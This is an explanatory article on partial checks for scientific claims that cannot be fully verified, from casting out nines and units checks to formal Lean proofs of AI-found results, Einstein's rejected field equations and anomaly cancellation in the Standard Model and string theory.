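# Partial checks on scientific claims that cannot be fully verified

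## What is a partial check, and why do scientists rely on them?

Scientists often have to judge a formula, proof or theory that they cannot verify in full, so they test the parts they can. Journal refereeing is a common example. Suppose a physicist is asked to review a paper with a new formula for the rate at which a hot gas loses heat. The derivation fills ninety pages and took the authors eight months, but the referee has a day. Referees typically spend even less time than that. Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) reported a median of five hours to write a review, and *Scientific sinkhole* reported survey medians of four hours for a first review and two for a review of a revised manuscript.

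Nobody redoes eight months of work in that time, but the referee can check whether both sides of the formula have the same units. She can set the gas temperature equal to that of its surroundings, where the heat loss must be zero, and see whether the formula gives zero. She can compare one of its consequences with an old measurement, rework the two steps that seem most likely to contain an error, and ask the authors (through the editor) why they dropped a term on page 40. If all of this goes well, she will probably recommend publication, even though the formula may still be wrong.

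*Full verification* of a claim means establishing everything its truth depends on, either by checking every step of the derivation or by repeating the whole experiment and its analysis. A *partial check* is a test that a correct claim should pass but that some wrong claims pass too. All five of the referee's tests are partial checks, and for each one a failure is more conclusive than a pass. For example, if the units disagree, the formula is wrong as written, whatever the ninety pages contain, whereas agreement rules out only one family of mistakes.

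### False passes, false alarms and detection rates

Casting out nines, an old method for checking arithmetic by hand, is simple enough to show exactly what a partial check catches and misses. To check a product such as 347 × 286, you add the digits of each number and keep adding until one digit is left. Here, 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, which gives 5, and 2 + 8 + 6 = 16, which gives 7. You then multiply those two digits and reduce the result the same way, so 5 × 7 = 35, which gives 8. The digits of the correct product must also reduce to 8, and those of 99,242 do, since they add up to 26. If someone makes a carrying error and writes 99,342, the digits add up to 27, which reduces to 9, so the answer must be wrong.

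Now suppose the person multiplied correctly but swapped two digits when copying the answer, and wrote 99,422. The digits still add up to 26, so the check passes even though the answer is off by 180.

Casting out nines compares remainders after division by nine, so it misses exactly those errors that are multiples of nine. Because ten is one more than nine, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on each leave a remainder of 1, and any whole number therefore leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. Swapping digits doesn't change that sum, so the resulting error is always a multiple of nine and the check misses it.

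The swapped answer is a *false pass*, a wrong claim that passes a check. A *false alarm* is a correct claim that fails one, usually because someone misapplied the check or expected the wrong answer. Here, a false alarm would require a mistake by the checker, such as adding 3 + 4 + 7, getting 15, and rejecting the correct answer, 99,242. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims, or of deliberately planted errors, that a check catches. If wrong answers fell at random, about one in nine would pass, for a detection rate of roughly 89%. The rate for swapped digits is zero, so a detection rate means little without the kind of error it applies to.

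A second check can help if it catches errors that the first one misses. Since 286 is 26 × 11, the product must be divisible by 11. The correct answer is divisible by 11, but 99,422 leaves a remainder of 4. Casting out threes would not have helped, because any error that is a multiple of nine is also a multiple of three.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool that screens mathematical proofs before experts spend time on them. A screen that rejected every proof would catch all the invalid ones but be useless, so OSVerify is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rarely rejecting a valid one. To do this, it separates proposing errors from deciding whether they are real. False alarms are a problem in practice. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a different AI checker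 on 21 proofs whose status experts had already settled, and the checker failed to verify three of the valid ones.

Flawed work can also pass several checks in a row. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that the mathematician Q. Tang wrote with AI help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, after which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The models that wrote and reviewed the proof all came from OpenAI, and it seems likely that they had blind spots in common. If so, repeating the review was like repeating casting out nines, which misses the same errors each time.

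The exact claim being checked also matters. According to the same *Notes*, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that had passed OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. The internal review gave eleven false passes if the claim was that the written proofs were correct. If the claim was only that the theorems were true, the review may have reached the right verdict without sufficient grounds.

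### Why full verification is often out of reach

Length is the most obvious obstacle to full verification. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a far longer proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reading them at fifty pages a day, which is extremely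 fast for mathematics, would take almost fourteen years.

Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel does the checking. It has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as the Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the communities around Lean and its library Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. According to their joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), they had established that the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is identical to that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

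So a proof written in this way, called a *formal proof*, can be fully verified without anyone reading it through. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof and not the meaning of the statement, so people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in plain words. They also can't rely on a proof just because it compiles. The same survey cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

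The match was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis, since experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, but it was the hard part for Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematician's sense, and a committee of five physicists examined the claim. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory at all. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official statement of the prize problem expressly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties are proved too. The committee and the blog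 post can both be right, because the tests concern which theory the proof constructs, while the objection concerns how much has to be proved about it. A proof checker could not settle either question.

A formal proof also does not necessarily verify the paper published with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two proofs. Because the code and the paper differ, reading the paper carefully does not check the code.

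Formal proof used to take too much work to be practical in almost all cases. Formalising the Kepler proof, for example, took more than a decade. The time required has since fallen sharply. Anthropic (2026) reports that its agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant for the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Field studies and clinical trials have no comparable method, so people still have to check them. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, at only a few hours per paper.

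Some claims could not be fully verified on any budget. The raw data may be confidential or lost, so a checker sees only the tables. A proof may not exist yet. Physicists have relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades because its predictions match experiment extremely well, but the "mass gap", the claim that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains unproved. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that he guesses a proof is far off. In other cases, no feasible experiment exists. Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at Wits University, calls this the biggest obstacle for quantum gravity in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, because experimenters cannot easily reach its characteristic energies. Experts have to judge string theory, one candidate theory of quantum gravity, without evidence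 from such experiments, and a layperson would be even less able to judge a new version of it.

### What the checks examine

A useful way to sort partial checks is by what the checker looks at, because that determines which claims a check suits and how much the checker needs to know.

| The check examines | Typical checks | Suits best |
|---|---|---|
| The result itself | Units, limiting cases, symmetries, casting out nines | Formulas; totals and averages in a data set |
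| Its consequences | Side predictions, conflicts with known facts | Theories; formulas that someone can measure against |
| The steps | Spot-checks, step-by-step review | Proofs, long calculations, the processing of data |
| The author | Cross-examination, track record, quality of the writing | Any claim, though usually as weak evidence |

Checks on the result take little work because they ignore how the author got there. The referee used a *limiting case* when she set the two temperatures equal. A limiting case is an extreme or special setting of the variables in which the right answer is already known. Data sets allow similar tests. If twenty people each gave a whole-number rating, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 cannot be right. Checks on the result are less useful for proofs, since a theorem can look reasonable and still have a broken proof.

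Theories are usually too big to test whole, so scientists check a *side prediction*, a testable consequence of the theory that is not the claim itself. If the prediction fails, the theory may be false, or someone may have made a mistake in deriving the prediction. This makes false alarms harder to rule out than when checking units.

Checking the steps works well for proofs because a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. A *spot-check*, which fully verifies a chosen or random sample of the steps, can therefore quickly show that a proof fails. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival attempt at the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with no machine-checked proof behind it. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Passing a spot-check would not have shown that the proof was correct,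 because finding 900 sound pages would not rule out an error in the other 40.

When people can follow neither the result nor the steps, they judge the author, meaning the person or AI system that produced the claim. They look at past work, or they ask questions and compare the answers with each other and with known facts, which is *cross-examination*. They also judge by the writing, more than they might admit. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would once also have been a terrible mathematical writer, and that "AI has broken that signal." Bad writing also seems to have become a less reliable sign of bad mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) considers some of the results groundbreaking,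 but reports that one mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Several of the papers have since needed amendment or retraction, but an editor who judged them by their prose would have rejected good mathematics too.

### Two questions about a pass

The referee's formula could have the right units and vanish at equal temperatures, but still be too large by a factor of two everywhere else. She can use probability to work out how confident she should be after the formula passes her tests. The answer depends on what share of such errors the tests catch and how likely the formula was to be right before she began. Passing many tests can add little confidence if they all check for the same thing.

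It is also unclear whether the checks still work when the author knows far more than the checker. Most of them developed among colleagues of roughly equal skill whose errors were accidental. The check digit on a credit card has the same limitation. Hans Peter Luhn's formula catches most mistyped numbers but does not stop a forger, who can compute a digit that fits. A false claim can pass checks in a similar way if it was developed under pressure to look right, even if its author intended no deceit. The step-by-step checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* had trouble with flawed proofs that presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, in areas where the underlying model had limited knowledge. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page argument behind it.

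## What do units, limiting cases and symmetries reveal about a formula?

Units, limiting cases and symmetries are usually the first things a physicist checks in a formula. A pulley problem from first-year physics shows how much these checks can miss. Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from the ends of a light string that runs over a frictionless pulley, so the heavier one falls and pulls the lighter one up. Let g be the acceleration of a freely falling body (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and a the acceleration of m₁, counted as positive when m₁ falls. The right answer is

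a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

Suppose someone makes a mistake in the derivation and gets

a = g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²).

For masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, the right formula gives 0.33g and the wrong one gives 0.6g, which is 80% too high. The wrong formula still passes most of the checks a careful physicist would try first.

### Units and dimensional analysis

The wrong formula passes the units check because the square kilograms cancel, leaving the units of g. If the mistake had been only in the numerator, giving g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁ + m₂), the right-hand side would have had an extra factor of kilograms and failed the check. Strassler (2022), in *Dimensional Analysis*, describes using such mismatches to find errors in his own research and to work out where a student went wrong. The check requires a formula written in letters rather than numbers, which is one reason Morin (2007), in *Strategies for Solving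 Problems*, tells students to put in the numerical values last.

*Dimensional analysis* goes further and determines which formulas the units allow. Its main result is the *Buckingham pi theorem*. Suppose a problem involves n quantities whose units combine k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time. You can then rewrite any law connecting the quantities as a relation among n − k *dimensionless groups*, combinations whose units cancel. To find the groups, you multiply unknown powers of the n quantities and require every dimension to cancel. That gives k equations for n unknown exponents, which leaves n − k independent solutions. Edgar Buckingham published the theorem in 1914, but course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare trace the method to Lord Rayleigh in 1877 and list earlier versions of the theorem by Vaschy (1892) and Riabouchinsky (1911).

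The pulley problem has four quantities: a, g, m₁ and m₂. Their units involve mass, length and time, but length and time occur only together, as length divided by time squared, so only two dimensions are independent. That leaves two dimensionless groups, a/g and m₁/m₂, and the law must have the form a/g = f(m₁/m₂) for some function f. The masses enter as a ratio because the ratio doesn't change with the units. If a/g depended on m₁ alone, the formula would predict a different motion for the same pulley when someone entered the mass in grams instead of kilograms.

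The theorem places no restriction on f. Both pulley formulas have the required form, but so does the absurd a = g(m₁/m₂)⁷. In Morin's pendulum example, the units determine the frequency only up to an unknown function of the angle of swing. That function is close to 1 for small swings, but a pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer to reach the bottom than the small-swing formula predicts. A units check cannot detect the difference.

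Units don't determine pure numbers either. Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, consider light passing a star of mass m at a distance r. When the bending is slight, dimensional analysis suggests that the light bends by an angle of αGm/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and α is an unknown number. Newton's theory gives α = 2 and Einstein's general relativity gives α = 4. Measurements agree with 4 to within 0.02%, but a units check could not have decided between the two theories because both answers have the right units.

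In rare cases, a useful formula fails a units check. Bolster and colleagues point out that engineers often use formulas for the flow of water in channels and pipes, such as the Manning formula, whose two sides have different units as written. These formulas can still give useful answers because their numerical coefficients were fitted to measurements in one set of units.

Particle physicists often deliberately give up part of the units check by choosing units in which the speed of light c and the quantum constant ħ both equal 1, which makes long calculations much easier to write. With c = 1, length and time have the same dimension. With ħ = 1 as well, mass has the dimension of an inverse length. Only one of the three dimensions is then independent, so the two sides of a formula have to match in one dimension instead of three. Because speed is a pure number when c = 1, someone who wrote ½mv³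 instead of ½mv² for the kinetic energy of a slow body would pass the check in these units but fail it in kilograms, metres and seconds.

Putting the constants back at the end does not recover the lost information, because some power of c will always repair the units. Here the result would be ½mv³/c. A limiting case exposes the mistake. When c is very large compared with v, the formula should reduce to ½mv², but ½mv³/c shrinks towards zero. A reader commenting on Strassler's article points out more generally that anyone free to insert G, c and ħ can make any relation between physical quantities dimensionally correct. Dimensional analysis therefore depends on knowing which constants are irrelevant to the problem. For the pulley, that means assuming that neither quantum mechanics nor the speed of light matters.

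### Choosing an informative limit

Limiting cases catch some errors that units miss. If someone doubled the correct pulley formula, the units would still match, but setting m₂ to zero would give an acceleration of 2g. A mass with nothing on the other end of the string should fall at g, so the doubled formula must be wrong.

The squared formula is harder to catch. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) uses this same pulley to teach guessing from special cases. The notes define x = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which runs from −1 to 1, and set a/g = f(x), where f is the function to be guessed. When m₂ is negligible, m₁ falls freely, so f(1) = 1. When m₁ is negligible, f(−1) = −1, and when the masses are equal they balance, so f(0) = 0. The notes then propose the simplest guess, f(x) = x, which is correct. But the squared formula, which becomes f(x) = 2x/(1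 + x²), also fits these three points exactly.

The formula also passes a symmetry check. The pulley's behavior doesn't depend on which mass is called m₁, so exchanging the labels should only reverse the sign of a, and it does. Because of this symmetry, only two of the four tests (equal masses, m₁ zero, m₂ zero and the exchange) are independent. A formula that changes sign under the exchange must give zero for equal masses, since zero is the only number equal to its own negative. And if it is right when m₂ is zero, it must also be right when m₁ is zero.

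A better test is to check how the acceleration changes close to a limit. Both formulas give zero for equal masses, but they differ when the masses are slightly unequal. Take masses of 101 g and 99 g. The weight of the extra 2 g has to move 200 g in total, so the acceleration should be 0.01g. The wrong formula gives 0.02g. In general, for masses m + δ and m − δ with δ small, the right formula gives gδ/m and the wrong one gives very nearly 2gδ/m. This is called the *first-order* behaviour because it is proportional to the first power of δ.

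For the pulley, that argument about weights works for any pair of masses, so a checker who thought of it could have derived the whole formula. In harder problems, usually only an approximate argument is available. The pulley also has an approximate argument, which applies when one mass is much lighter than the other, such as 1 g and 100 g. The light mass accelerates upwards at almost g, so the string must pull with about twice its weight, roughly the weight of a 2 g mass. The same tension reduces the heavy mass's acceleration by about 2%, to 0.98g, whereas the wrong formula gives 0.9998g.

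| Test | Expected | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal masses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m₂ = 0 | g | g | g |
| m₁ = 0 | −g | −g | −g |
| Exchange of the masses | Sign reverses | Sign reverses | Sign reverses |
| 101 g and 99 g | 0.01g | 0.01g | 0.02g |
| 100 g and 1 g | About 0.98g | 0.98g | 0.9998g |

Even the first-order tests don't prove that a formula is right. The function f(x) = x + x³(1 − x²)² passes every test in the table to within rounding, but for masses of 2 kg and 1 kg it gives an acceleration of 0.36g, about 9% too much. An ordinary slip in algebra is unlikely to produce that function, though, so a checker should be considerably more confident in a formula that passes the first-order tests, unless the author designed it to pass them.

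A limiting case is most useful when the plausible wrong answers disagree with the right one there. In an exercise by Morin, a person throws a ball at speed v from a cliff of height h, at the angle that makes it travel farthest. The student has to pick out the formula for the horizontal distance from six candidates, all with the right units. With no cliff (h = 0), the distance should be v²/g, which eliminates only two of the six. A very weak throw from a high cliff is much more informative. The ball then takes about as long to land as if it had been dropped, √(2h/g), so the greatest distance it can travel sideways is about v√(2h/g). Only one candidate, (v²/g)√(1 + 2gh/v²), approaches this value.

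### Symmetries and conservation laws

A symmetry check tests a formula at all values of its variables, whereas a limiting case tests it only at or near one setting. The University of Maryland's *Using Units, Limits, and Symmetries* gives the example of two bodies that orbit each other at a distance a. The formula √(G(2m₁ + m₂)/a³) for their frequency of rotation has the right units, but its value would change if the two bodies swapped names, so it must be wrong. Another example in the notes is the equatorial bulge of a star that rotates slowly with angular frequency ω. An observer standing on his head would see the star turn the other way but bulge by the same amount, so the bulge cannot be proportional to ω or ω³, although it could be proportional to ω².

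A symmetry check rules out only formulas that lack the symmetry, so the squared pulley formula passes. The checker also has to be sure that the symmetry applies to the problem. This can be very difficult in quantum theories, where a symmetry of the classical equations sometimes fails. Physicists call such a failure an anomaly.

Conservation laws often provide a stricter test. Suppose the 2 kg mass falls one metre and the 1 kg mass rises one metre, starting from rest. Gravity releases 9.8 joules, all of which must become kinetic energy of the two masses. The speed predicted by the wrong formula would give them 17.6 joules, 7.8 more than gravity released. This check exposes the error for every pair of masses except those for which the wrong and correct formulas agree.

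Energy conservation works so well here because the pulley problem has one unknown and the law gives one equation, so the check amounts to a second derivation. In Morin's similar example, a moving ball hits a stationary one and no energy is lost, and the formulas for the two final speeds must conserve both energy and momentum. Only two pairs of speeds do, and one of them describes balls that never touched. In a problem with fifty unknowns, the same two laws would rule out far less.

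### How Einstein rejected nearly correct equations

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Units/Dimensions and Limiting cases* (2017) defines a limiting-case check as a comparison between the formula's value in the limit and "what we expect". If the expectation is wrong, a correct formula fails the check. This can happen simply because the checker misreads what a symbol stands for. ComPADRE's teaching page *The special case tool* rejects (2πR)(πr²) as the volume of a doughnut because the volume should be zero when the inner radius r equals the outer radius R. The rejection is correct for those definitions. But if R is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube and r is the radius of the tube, the same expression is the standard formula, and a checker who assumed the first definitions would wrongly reject it.

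Albert Einstein made a much subtler mistake of this kind. In 1912 he was looking for the equations of general relativity, which describe how matter curves space and time, and he wrote his attempts in what historians call the Zurich notebook. In the limiting case of weak gravity that does not change with time, any candidate had to reproduce Newton's theory, which observations had confirmed extensively.

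Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, told him about a measure of curvature due to Bernhard Riemann, from which Einstein formed a simpler quantity, the Ricci tensor. *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?* (Norton, 2005) reconstructs what happened next. The tensor contained three terms that do not belong in the Newtonian limit. Einstein removed them by allowing only coordinates (the numbers that label points in space and time) that meet what is now called the harmonic condition. Restricting the coordinates was legitimate because Newton's equations hold only in some coordinate systems. Einstein wrote in the notebook that the result was certain.

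Einstein ran into trouble when he considered static fields. In general relativity, ten numbers at each point, the components of the *metric*, determine the distances and times between neighbouring points. Einstein expected that in a static field only the component for time would vary from place to place, so that space would be flat and obey the geometry taught in school. He had modelled gravity on what an accelerating observer experiences, and for uniform acceleration space does stay flat. Norton argues that Einstein wrongly assumed all static fields would share this property. The flat-space metric does not satisfy the harmonic condition, so the candidate seemed to fail. On the page with the static case Einstein wrote "special case probably incorrect", which suggests he doubted the expected answer. But he kept the expectation and dropped the harmonic condition.

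The editorial note *Research Notes on Relativity*, in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, treats the failure as inevitable once Einstein had made that assumption about static fields. According to Renn's *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf*, Einstein had written down the correct field equations in their approximate form for weak gravity in 1912, but then discarded them.

Newton's theory did not require space to be flat. As *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) explains, the curvature of space does not affect the motion of bodies in the Newtonian limit, so the candidate could have reproduced all of Newton's predictions. Einstein was right to demand agreement with Newton, but he also assumed that space was flat in this limit, which the evidence for Newton's theory did not support. He had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong,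 and had noted that it fails on a rotating disk. He did not realise that it also fails for weak static fields until November 1915, when he calculated the orbit of Mercury.

In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, with equations that did not come from Riemann's curvature, and Einstein spent more than two years on it. The flat-space assumption does not fully explain this detour. After giving up on the Ricci tensor, Einstein split off a part of it that fitted all his expectations, including flat space, but in the notebook he abandoned that part almost at once. Historians call it the November tensor because he published equations based on it on November 4, 1915, three weeks before the final ones.

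Einstein gave two reasons afterwards. He told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had wrongly concluded that the equations did not give Newton's approximation. He also wrote that he had been unable to prove the conservation laws because he had not recognised which quantities naturally represent the gravitational field. Norton thinks Einstein gave up on that proof mostly because the calculation had so many terms in the form he was using. If so, Einstein never finished the conservation check, and the equations did not fail it.

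Historians disagree about the first reason, since the notebook appears to show the November tensor passing the Newtonian test. According to Norton, most of the scholars who reconstructed the notebook rely on a distinction drawn by Jürgen Renn and Tilman Sauer. Today a physicist chooses special coordinates only to make the comparison with Newton, and the theory remains valid in all coordinates. On this majority view, Einstein did not know he could do this and treated the condition on the coordinates as a permanent part of the theory. Renn and Sauer call such a condition a coordinate restriction. The tensor had the Newtonian form only with that restriction, so he would have had to reject the tensor or accept a much less general theory.

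Norton holds the minority view that Einstein understood the modern method and used it until he reached the November tensor. He conjectures that Einstein then went wrong by treating coordinate systems as physically real, an error Einstein is known to have made soon afterwards in an argument against equations that hold in all coordinates. *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) mentions that the pages on which Einstein used the harmonic condition contain no check of how far it limited the theory. This seems to favour Norton, because Einstein would have needed such a check if the condition had been a permanent restriction.

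Einstein's recollections are not decisive. Norton allows that Einstein may have misremembered the Newtonian problem, which perhaps concerned only the Ricci tensor. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, find that the account Einstein gave later in life of how he reached the final equations does not match his writings from the time. Räz (2015), in *Gone Till November*, looks for weaknesses in both views and considers what could settle the disagreement. Norton accepts that no single piece of evidence settles it.

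## What does anomaly cancellation test?

An anomaly occurs when a quantum theory loses a symmetry of its classical equations. Some anomalies are harmless, and experiments have measured their effects. But an anomaly in a gauge symmetry makes a theory inconsistent, so anyone who proposes a new theory has to show that its gauge anomalies add up to zero. This check often takes little more than arithmetic, even when nobody can solve the theory.

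### How a symmetry fails

The standard example concerns handedness. Electrons, quarks and the other particles of matter are *fermions*, and they all spin. A massless fermion is right-handed if it spins about its direction of motion like a right-handed screw, and left-handed if it spins the other way. The classical equations for massless charged fermions don't allow electric and magnetic fields to change the balance between right-handed and left-handed particles, but the quantum theory does.

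Adler's *Anomalies* gives several ways to see why, one of which uses an imaginary particle. Quantum calculations add up the effects of particles that briefly appear and vanish, and some of these sums are infinite. A physicist can cancel the infinite part by adding an imaginary fermion of very large mass M, then let M grow without limit so that the fermion drops out. But mass mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, so the fermion violates the symmetry by an amount proportional to M. Its relevant effect on light shrinks only as 1/M, so the product of the two approaches a fixed value as M grows, and part of the violation remains after the fermion has dropped out.

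The anomaly determines how fast a particle called the neutral pion decays into two photons, which experiments can measure. Adler recalls that the calculated amplitude for this decay was three times too small with a single set of quarks, but correct if each quark came in three varieties, now called colours. This was some of the first evidence for colour.

The symmetry that fails here is *global*, meaning that it relates physically different states, and a theory can be consistent without it. A *gauge symmetry* relates different descriptions of the same state. For example, the equations for electromagnetism use a field with four components at each point, although light has only two polarisations. Gauge symmetry ensures that the extra components never affect experimental results. If an anomaly breaks the gauge symmetry, the extra components can affect results, and the theory may then predict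 negative probabilities or probabilities that don't add up to one.

The anomaly is easy to calculate. The simplest quantum correction, a triangular diagram with a force field attached at each corner, gives its exact size, and Adler explains that more complicated corrections don't change it. A checker therefore needs only a list of the fermions and their charges.

### The sums for the Standard Model

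The Standard Model describes all known particles and forces except gravity. Its matter comes in three *generations*, which differ only in the masses of their particles. The lightest consists of the up quark, the down quark, the electron and its neutrino. The model's forces are the strong force, which acts on colour, the weak force, and a force that acts on a charge called *hypercharge*. A particle's hypercharge is its electric charge minus ½ if it is the upper member of a weak pair, such as the left-handed up quark, or plus ½ if it is the lower member. If the weak force doesn't act on a particle, its hypercharge equals its electric charge.

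To do the sums, physicists list every fermion as left-handed, replacing each right-handed particle with its left-handed antiparticle, which has the opposite hypercharge. The hypercharges for one generation are all whole numbers in units of one sixth.

| Left-handed fermions | States | Hypercharge of each (in sixths) | Contribution to sum | Contribution to sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down quarks, three colours | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
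| Anti-up quark, three colours | 3 | −4 | −12 | −192 |
| Anti-down quark, three colours | 3 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Neutrino and electron | 2 | −3 | −6 | −54 |
| Positron | 1 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **0** | **0** |

The sum of cubes comes from a triangle with the hypercharge field at all three corners. The plain sum comes from a triangle with hypercharge at one corner and gravity, which acts on all fermions alike, at the other two. The strong and weak forces each add one more condition. For the strong force, the hypercharges of the quarks of any one colour must add up to zero: 1 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 0. For the weak force, the hypercharges of the three coloured quark pairs and the one lepton pair must cancel: 3 × 1 − 3 = 0. These are the four sum rules that Adler says the Standard Model satisfies.

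The sum of cubes catches errors that the plain sum misses. If someone left out the quarks, the hypercharges of the electron, neutrino and positron would still add up to zero, but their cubes would add up to 162, making the theory inconsistent. The quarks contribute the −162 needed to cancel this.

The four conditions together are very strict. Suppose the hypercharges of the five rows were unknown, with the first equal to y. The weak-force condition makes the hypercharge of the neutrino and electron −3y. The strong-force condition makes the anti-up and anti-down values add up to −2y, and the plain sum then makes the positron's value 6y. If y is not zero, substituting these into the sum of cubes makes the product of the anti-up and anti-down values −8y², so the two values must be −4y and 2y. The conditions therefore give back the whole table, apart from the overall scale and which antiquark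 gets which value, which makes the check nearly a second derivation, like energy conservation for the pulley.

Anomaly cancellation also explains why a hydrogen atom must be neutral. A proton consists of two up quarks and one down quark, so its electric charge is 3y + ½, while the electron's is −3y − ½. These charges add to zero for any y, and experiments confirm to extremely high precision that hydrogen is neutral.

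Theories that don't describe our world can pass too. If quarks came in five colours, with electric charges of 3/5 and −2/5 instead of 2/3 and −1/3, protons would contain five quarks, but all four sums would still be zero. The sums also don't depend on the number of generations, because each generation contributes zero. Adding a right-handed neutrino with no hypercharge, which many physicists suspect exists, would leave them unchanged as well. If the neutrino's hypercharge were also unknown, the four equations would no longer determine the other particles' hypercharges.

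For some theories, the check tests nothing. *Grand unified* theories combine the strong, weak and hypercharge forces into one, with a larger group of symmetries. In the version based on the group SU(5), the fermions come in two sets whose anomalies cancel each other, so the check would fail if one were omitted. Adler points out that with the groups SO(10) and E₆, any set of fermions is free of anomalies, so a mistaken list would also pass. Anomalies did not rule out the simplest SU(5) theory, which failed because it predicted that protons would decay faster than experiments allow.

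### Green, Schwarz and the number 496

In 1984, Michael Green and John Schwarz found a much more surprising cancellation in string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings. The theories they studied have *supersymmetry*, which pairs every fermion with a *boson* (the photon is one example), and ten dimensions of space and time. Gravity can also have anomalies in ten dimensions, and many physicists expected anomalies to rule out string theories that contained gauge forces.

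Each gauge field in these theories has one fermion as its partner. If each of these fermions counts as +1 in the part of the gravitational anomaly that is hardest to cancel, the fermion partner of the graviton, the particle that carries gravity, counts as −495, and the one remaining fermion counts as −1. The total is zero only if there are exactly 496 gauge fields. The number of gauge fields is called the *dimension* of the gauge group, and it is 12 for the Standard Model.

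The gauge forces impose a separate condition. For SO(N), the group of rotations in N dimensions, one term that nothing else can cancel is proportional to N − 32, so N must be 32. The dimension of SO(N) is N(N − 1)/2, which is 496 for N = 32, so two quite different calculations had led to the same group. The remaining anomalies cancelled against the effects of another field already in the theory. The group E₈×E₈, two copies of a group of dimension 248, also met every condition.

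This persuaded many physicists to take string theory seriously. The mathematics fixes the numbers −495 and 32, so Green and Schwarz could not have adjusted them to get agreement. The result also gave physicists a reason to look for a string theory with the group E₈×E₈. None was known at the time, but four physicists at Princeton built one within months. It could accommodate the forces of the Standard Model, including the weak force's distinction between left and right.

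Two other groups of dimension 496 also passed. One consists of 496 copies of U(1), the symmetry group of electromagnetism, and the other of E₈ with 248 copies of U(1). No known string theory had either group, but for about 25 years nobody could show that theories with these groups were inconsistent. In 2010, Allan Adams, Oliver DeWolfe and Washington Taylor showed that they were, because the cancellation could not be made compatible with both supersymmetry and the gauge symmetry of the U(1) factors. Both groups were false passes, since the sums did not test whether the cancellation was compatible with the rest of the theory.

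Both surviving groups may give consistent theories, but neither theory necessarily describes nature. No experiment has found supersymmetry or extra dimensions. Anomaly cancellation can show that a theory is impossible, but a theory that passes may still describe just one of many possible worlds, like the one with five colours. Whether this kind of consistency is a reason to trust a theory before anyone can test it is a separate dispute.

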